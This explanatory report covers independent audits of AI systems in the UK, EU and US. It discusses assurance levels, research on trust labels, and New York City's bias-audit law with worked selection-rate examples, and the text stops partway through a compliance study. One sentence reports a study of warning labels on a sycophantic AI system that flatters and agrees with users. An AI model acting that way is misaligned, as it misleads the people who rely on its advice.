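# Independent audits of AI as a regulatory tool in the UK, the EU and the US

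## What is an AI audit, and what is meant by an "ecosystem of trust"?

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The system may be anything from a program that ranks job applicants to a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Governments in the UK, the EU and the US have taken up the idea because most people who buy, regulate or are affected by AI systems cannot inspect them, and have reason not to rely on the seller's word alone.

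Auditing developed as a financial practice. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and auditing later spread to workplace safety, food and data protection. Social scientists use the word differently. Since the 1950s they have run "audit studies", field experiments that look for discrimination by, for example, answering job advertisements with matched CVs under different names. Both senses are now used for AI. The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) noted that people were using "audit" inconsistently, sometimes for a check of records and conduct against rules and sometimes for a test that feeds inputs to a system and observes the outputs.

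"Assurance" is the wider term for all the activities (audits, tests, certification, impact assessments) that give others grounds for confidence in a system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "audit" only for the technical examination of a system and "assurance" for that examination plus a review of the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

### The parts of an audit

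The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, adopted a list of an audit's parts from accountancy in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). An audit needs a subject matter, suitable criteria, evidence, a conclusion and three parties: the party responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the result.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) shows how these fit together with an illustrative case. A growing company has built its own AI system to sift job applications and wants to know whether the system introduces bias.

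The object of the audit is the sifting system, but someone still has to decide what that system includes. An audit of the scores alone leaves out how recruiters use them. In the example, the auditor and the company's staff decide the scope together.

"Unfair bias" is too vague to serve as a criterion. The auditor needs a definition of bias, a way to measure it and a range of acceptable results. These should come from published standards because, as the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Suppose the system passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, and the auditor needs a criterion to judge whether that is acceptable. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), advises evaluators to set the acceptable range before they run the test.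 They also have to choose the definition themselves. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another, so no technical procedure can make that choice.

The auditor gathers evidence by asking the company for data and access to the system, then measuring which applicants get through. Under CDEI's accounting model, there must be enough evidence and it must be of the right kind. Fifty applications would probably be too few, and five thousand invented ones might be enough in number but still of little use for learning about real applicants.

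The auditor in this case is a third party, meaning a body that neither built nor uses the system, though the company may still pay for the audit. In the government's example, the auditor also helps the developers correct the system. This is useful to the company but awkward if the same auditor must later judge whether the correction worked.

The auditor finds that the model is more likely to pass applicants who live in a certain area, and home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. Strictly speaking, this is a finding and not a conclusion, because it does not state whether the system meets the criterion.

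It also mentions no audience except the developers, who receive the auditor's recommendations. A report that only the company reads can improve the system, but it gives a rejected applicant no reason to trust the system.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives an opinion that the subject meets the criteria in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and checking whether figures are plausible, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the subject fails the criteria.

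An auditor giving reasonable assurance on the CV-sifting system might recalculate the pass rates from the original applications and check that no records are missing. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the company's own bias test and interview the people who ran it. The company could describe itself as "independently audited" after either type of audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best practice of January 2026 at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Several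 of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for them. But the scale shows how much the reader must still take on trust from the company, which the word "audited" alone does not.

### What an audit is not

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is the narrower task of confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An audit can include both. For example, a company that reports its own model's score on a chemistry test has published an evaluation. An auditor would ask whether the company ran the test properly, whether the test measures the danger in question, and what score would have been cause for alarm.

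Red-teaming means attacking a system to make it misbehave. Bogen points out that red-teaming exercises have two different aims. Some look for unforeseen harms, which requires many varied testers who are free to use the system as real users would. Others test a particular safeguard, which may require specialists who know exactly what behaviour they are trying to draw out. In both cases, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried.

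An impact assessment describes a system's likely effects on people, equality or the environment. The organisation that plans to use the system often writes it. Canada's government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems. When CDEI described the questionnaire in 2021, it had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. An auditor could later check the answers.

Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, organisation or person has met a fixed standard. An audit can supply the evidence, but Mökander and colleagues distinguish the two because certification also needs standards settled in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An audit can also end in a list of problems rather than a statement that a standard has been met. Accreditation is a check by a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) that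 certifiers and testers are competent. In the EU, "conformity assessment" is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

Regulatory inspection is harder to separate from auditing, and CDEI classes it as a type of compliance audit. The main difference is power, since an inspector acts for the state and a bad result can have legal consequences, whereas a private auditor can usually only report. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, from audit standards, which set out how auditors must work.

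The research literature suggests that audit standards are badly underdeveloped. The August 2026 scoping review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* requires an audit to have independent auditors, use a standard or certification systematically, and examine risks at the level of the whole system. Over half of the documents in the review specify no explicit role for an auditor. The review counts more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. These figures describe publications, not the commercial market, where practice may be more settled. They are still a reason to ask what someone means by "audit".

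### Who asks, and how wide the question is

An internal audit is done by a company's own audit team, ideally one that reports directly to the board. The team can see almost everything and catch faults early. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that its findings are rarely shared outside the company and that outsiders give them little credit. Managers can also ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors have more credibility but often see much less.

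Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. At the low end, a company assesses itself. In the middle, a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider verifies what the company has done. At the high end, outsiders probe the system with no limits on what they may ask or how they may describe the results. A third-party audit can therefore fall well short of high independence, depending on who chose the systems to examine, who chose the questions and who decides what to publish.

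Bogen's other dimension is scope, which runs from exploratory through structured and focused to specific. In an exploratory audit of the CV-sifting system, auditors might ask rejected applicants and recruiters what is going wrong. A structured audit would work through a list of known harms. A focused one would use several methods to investigate a single harm, such as the treatment of disabled applicants. A specific one would calculate one ratio and compare it with a threshold. Specific audits give the results that are easiest to act on, but they are also the easiest to pass while something nobody thought to measure goes wrong. An audit's scope can vary separately from its independence.

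The right combination depends on the audit's purpose. Bogen sorts the purposes into four groups: informing people about a system's risks, evaluating whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, communicating the results, and changing what companies do. An audit that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

### Mökander's kinds of audit

Mökander and colleagues draw several further distinctions. A compliance audit compares a system or company with stated rules, which the company may have written itself. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong. This is closer to an adequacy assessment, a judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. Adversarial auditors work from outside without privileged access and mainly aim to expose harm, while collaborative auditors work with the company and aim to provide assurance. Audits can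 take place before or after release, and those after release can examine a system at one point in time or monitor it continuously.

Their main proposal is for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. One company typically trains the model and many others build products on it, so the group proposes audits at three levels. The CV-sifting system, for example, might be built on another company's language model.

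A *governance audit* examines the company that trained the model. The auditors review its management and quality controls, collect records of how it developed the model, and identify who is responsible for what. This type of audit requires the most access, including access to documents, staff and training data.

A *model audit* examines the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The group suggests testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how easily an attacker can extract training data from it, and its truthfulness. Auditors need access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes.

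An *application audit* checks whether the finished CV-sifting product has a legal purpose, whether it fits the uses the developer intended for the model, and how it affects applicants over time. Auditors often need to see only the product's inputs and outputs (black-box access).

The argument for auditing at all three levels is that each one misses something. Unjust discrimination depends on context and differs between legal systems, so an auditor who examines only the model can say little about it. An employer cannot examine how another company gathered its training data. The audits should also inform one another. The application auditor can use the model auditor's list of known weaknesses to decide where to look. The developer receives logs from the application, and its governance auditor checks that somebody reads them.

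The group concedes several of the weak points in its approach. A test of "truthfulness" may not measure truthfulness. Collaboration between auditor and company, which the group considers necessary, raises doubts about the auditor's independence. The group also leaves open who should do the auditing. Three years later, Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the developer as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it without reaching a customer.

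### From "ecosystem of trust" to "assurance ecosystem"

The phrase "ecosystem of trust" entered EU policy on AI with the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020. It referred to a proposed legal framework that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and give companies legal certainty. The Commission paired it with an "ecosystem of excellence", which covered research, investment and skills.

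The Commission wanted to encourage the adoption of AI as well as protect people, and it named lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use. For high-risk uses, it favoured compulsory checks before sale, perhaps by notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate for the purpose. It also wanted testing centres to make independent audits possible. It wrote, without giving evidence, "Independent assessment will increase trust and ensures objectivity."

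UK officials came to similar language through accountancy. In its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, CDEI called for an ecosystem of industry standards and professional services, and in 2020 it began work on AI assurance. By April 2021 the UK government was using the phrase "AI assurance ecosystem", which it explained with the example of a supermarket ready meal. Shoppers trust the meal because standards and checks run all the way back to the farm, and job applicants should be able to trust a recruitment tool on similar grounds. The government also predicted that assurance would become a significant industry in its own right, in which the UK's legal and professional services could excel. The UK's phrase thus centred on a market in services, whereas the Commission's centred on regulation. CDEI developed the UK approach further in its roadmap of December 2021.

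The two overlap a good deal. Legislators and regulators make the rules. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), turn general aims into criteria that an auditor can apply. Auditors and testing firms carry out the examinations, and accreditation bodies check their competence. Professional bodies train auditors and set codes of conduct, although the UK government reported in 2024 that no chartered professional body yet focused on AI assurance. Researchers develop methods, and civil society groups look for harms that the others have missed. The other participants are the companies being examined and the people who rely on the results.

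For the CV-sifting system, these form a chain. The applicant relies on the employer, who relies on the vendor's audit report. The report in turn depends on an auditor whose competence somebody has checked, working to criteria that somebody has agreed. If no one has agreed the criteria, the auditor and the vendor will choose them between themselves.

As of December 2026, the three jurisdictions have made different parts of this compulsory.

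| | Compulsory | Voluntary | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No general duty to commission an AI audit; regulators can inspect under existing laws | Audits, certification and other assurance that companies buy on the market | Measures to strengthen that market, such as standards and professional training |
| EU | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, by an outside body in some cases, under a law that takes effect in stages; yearly audits of the largest online platforms | Audits beyond what the law requires | A quality label for lower-risk systems, which the Commission floated in 2020 |
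| US | No general federal duty; New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, and state laws differ | Audits and outside tests that companies commission or agree to | Federal support for voluntary assurance, as in the VET AI Act, a Senate bill of 2024 |

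## Why should audits make people trust AI?

The case for auditing AI runs in four steps:

1. The people who buy AI systems, and the people those systems judge, cannot see how well the systems work.
2. They have little reason to take the seller's word for it.
3. A credible outsider can examine confidential material and report what it shows.
4. People will then trust good systems more and bad systems less.

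Few people dispute that AI systems are opaque or that sellers exaggerate. In 2021 the UK government wrote that assurance should fill an "information gap". It is much less certain that auditors see enough to fill it, or that the public responds sensibly to the auditors' findings.

### The market for lemons

The economic version of the argument comes from George Akerlof, an American economist who in 1970 described what happens to a used-car market when only the sellers know which cars are "lemons", or duds. The same reasoning applies to CV-sifting systems. Suppose a good system is worth £100,000 a year to an employer, a bad one is worth £20,000, and half of those on sale are bad. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay about the average, £60,000. If a good system costs its maker £70,000 a year to build and support, the maker loses money on every sale and eventually gives up. The share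 of bad systems then rises and employers lower their offers, until only bad systems remain. An audit that reliably distinguished good systems from bad would let makers of good ones charge up to £100,000, so they should be willing to pay for it.

In theory, good sellers could manage without an auditor. If proving quality costs nothing, the best sellers will do it, then the next best will do it so that buyers don't mistake them for the worst, and so on until buyers can infer that any seller who stays silent is bad. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, explain that this "unravelling" usually stops partway because sellers disclose selectively, bury bad news or add needless complexity. For example, an AI company can publish only the benchmark on which its model does well.

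AI differs from used cars in two respects. First, the buyer of a bad car usually finds out before long, but people struggle to judge an algorithm's predictions even after using it, according to evidence cited by Erlei and colleagues. An employer also rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done. This makes an outside check more valuable. Second, Akerlof's buyers suffer from the defect themselves, whereas a biased sifting system mainly harms applicants. An employer who is getting good staff may not pay more for a fair system. So the market gives companies some reason to commission audits of accuracy, but much less reason to commission audits of bias, unless the law or bad publicity makes bias expensive.

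### Claims that an outsider can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations kept to them. They compared this with flying, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions, norms and technology that surround aviation rather than on a manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety.

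Its remedy is the "verifiable claim", a falsifiable statement for which someone can offer evidence and arguments. "On last year's applications, women passed at no less than nine tenths of the men's rate" qualifies, while "We take fairness seriously" is too vague to test. Companies could settle many such claims by publishing the evidence, but they have legitimate reasons not to, including trade secrets, personal data and the risk of helping people misuse the system. Companies can also use these reasons as excuses. A third-party auditor can get round both problems by examining the confidential material and telling the public whether the claim is accurate. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a short update to the report, adds that auditors could release some of the information in anonymised or aggregated form.

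Both papers set conditions for audits to build trust. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that auditors need enough information about the system and strong professional and reputational reasons to tell the truth. They also said that governments, civil society and others must hold auditors accountable, and that private auditing should complement regulation, not replace it. They conceded that nobody can verify some important claims. Avin and colleagues add that auditing contributes to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. These conditions are not lenient, even though several of the authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such audits would examine.

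However, audits shift part of the problem of trust from the system to its auditor. An applicant who cannot assess a sifting system cannot assess its auditor either, and has to rely on the auditor's reputation, on accreditation or on the state. This is still some progress, because one auditor's reputation can cover many systems and the auditor has a lot to lose by lying. But the audited company often pays the auditor, and fear for their reputation did not stop Enron's auditors from approving misleading accounts.

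Avin and colleagues also distinguish trust in machines, which depends mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on motives and integrity. Their proposals mostly don't address motives. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises last year without learning whether it will keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

### Trust and trustworthiness

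The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, rather than simply to trust more. A person or thing is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable, but trust is other people's attitude towards it, so they can trust a fraud or distrust an honest seller. To judge who or what is trustworthy, in her view, people need evidence they can understand and check.

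The European Commission said in 2020 that independent assessment "will increase trust", which on this view is a success only when the system deserves that trust. Avin and colleagues are more careful and want developers to be able to earn trust "if they are trustworthy". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the goal "justified trust", and uses "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much the evidence warrants. This gap can grow without anyone lying, because each uneventful use makes people more comfortable and severe failures may be too rare to correct the impression.

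In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case that audits themselves can open such a gap. In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not observe everything these organisations did, so they examined the organisations' own systems for controlling quality, and the organisations produced the policies, records and indicators that auditors needed. In these "rituals of verification", as Power called them, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls were in order, which reassured readers even though nobody had established whether patients were getting better or students were learning.

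Verma and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, Pentland, who said that auditing turns something untrustworthy into a form that "auditors and the public can be comfortable with". They present this as a benefit. Power worries that audits can make people comfortable without informing them. An auditor of the CV-sifting vendor might find a written fairness policy, a named person in charge of it and minutes of quarterly reviews, even though nobody has ever counted which applicants got through.

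Defenders of auditing can accept most of this and reply that Power describes badly designed audits. An auditor who recalculates pass rates from real applications, states the criterion and publishes failures as well as successes tells readers something new. There is evidence that people use such information in simpler markets. In studies that Erlei and colleagues review, prominent hygiene grades moved customers towards restaurants with better grades. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients' choices, but gave providers a reason to select patients who would make their results look good. Audits that measure outcomes can also become rituals once companies know which number the auditor will check. The defence is therefore strongest when the auditor measures something close to what readers care about and readers know what was measured.

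### What labels do to people's trust

Most people will never read an audit report, so researchers have mainly tested labels and certificates. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated the same systems again, this time with the label.

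Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Across both trust and willingness to use the systems, the effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium. The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

The label's coverage is more troubling, because 20 of its 35 criteria concern security and data protection. In interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without accuracy measures could lead to "blind trust", and only two of the 12 said that the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Trust in the AI's medical, hiring and lending decisions went up anyway, which is uncomfortably close to what Power described.

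Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that labels can raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. Some participants saw a fictional AI system with a "trustworthy AI" label, and others saw the same system without one. In the two smaller experiments, which recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised trust by 0.8 to 2.6 points on seven-point scales. In the largest, which had a broader and mostly British sample, it raised trust by about 0.8 to 1 point. A label that listed the principles behind it had more effect than one that did not.

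People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. Akerlof's buyers would do the same, and they would be right if the unlabelled systems really were worse. But a small company with a good product may be unable to afford certification. The experiment may also exaggerate the loss of trust, because the researchers stated outright that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, which sellers don't usually tell buyers.

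In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with traffic-light labels for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with the level on the label, but people rated unlabelled products about the same as those labelled intermediate. If buyers generally think this way, a company whose product would get a low label does better by staying out of a voluntary scheme.

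Other studies found little or no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. Neither made much difference to trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust unchanged, though it rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

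That exception may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. In their largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group, which is more backing than a small logo can convey. People also disagree about who should provide that backing. Among the interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one wanted certification to be centralised so that companies could not invent their own labels, while another thought users should do it.

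### Does trust follow quality, or only the label?

The studies by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer found that people respond to the label. Participants were given descriptions of the systems but did not use them, so the studies could not test whether people can tell when the label is wrong.

When people have their own experience to go on, it seems to affect their trust more than a certificate does. Tausch and colleagues later told their participants whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed trust far more than the certificate had. It may not have made trust more accurate, since an investment's result depends on luck as well as the quality of the advice.

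*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI of an experiment with 644 people, describes a similar pattern. Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Beforehand, they trusted certified systems slightly more than uncertified ones (average scores of 3.53 and 3.19) and were a little less vigilant towards them. After use, trust depended most on how reliable the system actually was, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate. Certificates also helped users of unreliable systems to accept correct advice more often. The summary is second-hand, so the details deserve some caution. People can also only correct their trust through experience if they see the system's mistakes, which a rejected job applicant usually can't.

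People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI system that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. Among 2,610 participants, the more specific warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people.

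Erlei and colleagues tested the lemons argument most directly. In their experiment, 330 people judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each case, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, were right 15% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

If six of the ten systems are lemons, a random choice earns 13.5 coins on average, less than the 16.5 that the researchers expected people to earn alone. If everyone can see the systems' accuracy scores from earlier tests, they can rule out four of the lemons, but the other two score well in tests and fail in use. A random choice among the remaining six systems earns 19.5 coins on average, so even incomplete information can make a market worth entering.

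Participants used the scores to avoid lemons and earned more, although the benefit shrank when nine in ten systems were lemons. But they did not delegate more often. Another 30 people received full information and could always identify the one good system, yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly 20% less than if they had delegated them all. In this experiment, better information helped people avoid bad systems more than it made them rely on good ones. The information was also free and always correct because the researchers supplied it, whereas a real buyer would have to decide whether to believe the auditor.

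## How does a bias audit work, and what happened when New York City required one?

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The requirement covers software that helps employers choose between job applicants, much like the CV-sifting system in the earlier sections. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have these tools audited every year and publish the results, but it doesn't require them to stop using a tool that does badly. The idea was that applicants would read the results and avoid biased tools, so employers and software companies would switch to fairer ones to keep applicants.

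### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It applies only when these tools "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, three uses meet that test: relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

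Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. The law covers an employer who gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises one of the others to 40%, the law no longer covers the same software.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out further limits in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers tools that only screen people early in the process, but not tools that search a bank of CVs for possible candidates or invite people to apply. It applies only to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to one.

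The duty falls on employers and employment agencies, not on the company that built the tool, although that company can commission an audit and share it with its customers. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that an early version of the law would have put the duty on the software companies, and that lobbying by large employers and vendors helped change the text.

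An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have built, used or sold the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group, and must state when it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will be used and what it assesses. Candidates can ask for another method of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

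The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so the fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The compulsory part of the audit is simple arithmetic. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates:

- **Selection rate** = number of people in a group whom the tool selects ÷ number in the group who applied
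- **Impact ratio** = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

The auditor does this for men and women, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. The combinations matter because a tool can treat women and Asian applicants reasonably well on average and still reject an unusually high number of Asian women.

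Suppose the CV-sifting system selects 120 of 400 men and 42 of 200 women. The table also includes a much smaller employer with similar rates.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer, men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Large employer, women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Small employer, men | 40 | 12 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Small employer, women | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.67 |

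American employment lawyers would compare these ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has an adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The large employer's system would have had to select 48 women instead of 42 to reach 0.8.

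Under the rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may be able to justify it by showing that the tool tests something the job requires, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination case. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

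Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule and sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination. But the published ratio is also useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer, which turned out to be important.

### When the numbers are small

The two employers in the table have almost the same ratio, but the evidence against the large employer's tool is much stronger. If the large employer had chosen its 162 successful applicants at random, women would have received 42 places or fewer only about 1% of the time. A random choice of the small employer's 16 would have given women four places or fewer about 31% of the time. One more successful woman would have raised the small employer's ratio from 0.67 to 0.83.

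The city's own sample audit has the same problem. In it, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the sample below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are about 0.7% of the sample. Excluding such small groups keeps unreliable numbers out of the report, but those groups may never learn how the tool treats them. The rules could instead have required auditors to report a range of uncertainty around every ratio. DCWP's guidance doesn't require statistical significance and lets auditors decide whether there is enough data.

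### Tools that give scores

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide how high a score is high enough. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and uses a different rate:

- **Scoring rate** = number of people in a group who score above the median ÷ number in the group
- **Impact ratio** = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

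However, few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews, the outcome that affects applicants, is 0.33, but auditors don't calculate it.

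*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, along with the thresholds that employers actually use. This would make reports longer and harder to read, but the median seems a poor threshold for a tool meant to find the top few candidates.

### What the ratio leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity because employers already report those categories to the federal government. It doesn't cover disability or age, so a video-interview tool that marks down people with speech impairments could pass every calculation, as could a sifting system that rejects most people over 50.

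The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts who will be good at the job. With enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 but would be useless to the employer. A tool that checked for a nursing licence might have a low ratio for some group and still be reasonable. Equal selection rates are only one definition of fairness and can conflict with others.

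The data also leave out people who never applied, so the ratio doesn't reflect whether an employer's advertising reaches few women or its reputation puts them off. The exemption for tools that search for candidates leaves another gap, because software used to determine who hears about a job may affect the outcome as much as software used to screen applications.

The law also doesn't require any figures for human review, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 and considers asking for a human reviewer can't find out whether the reviewers at that company do better.

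### Whose data?

An audit should normally use "historical data", meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. Many employers have too few records, so several employers that use the same tool can pool theirs, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide what happens at any one company. Suppose employer A selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while employer B selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, for a ratio of 1.00. Employer A alone has a ratio of 0.60, but it could post the pooled result on its website and still comply with the law.

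If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use "test data", which the rules define as any data that is not historical. DCWP has set no standards for test data, beyond asking that the summary explain where it came from and why the auditor used it.

Gerchick's group studied how this worked in practice. The group was led from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that has campaigned for stronger audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

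Some of the test data was very poor. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Readers of reports based on pooled data usually couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Different employers' reports also contained identical results, possibly because of pooling.

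Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors from guessing either from names or other clues. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several, these applicants outnumbered everyone else.

This matters if, for example, the large employer also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 250, or 16.8%. If it selected every one, the rate would be 92 out of 250, or 36.8%. With the men's rate still at 30%, the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23 times the men's. The audit would report a ratio of 0.70 and note the 50 applicants separately.

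Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers. They found that up to 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, depending on who the missing applicants were. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all came from one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% makes it hard to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as reassuring.

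### Who published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to find out whether employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

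Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

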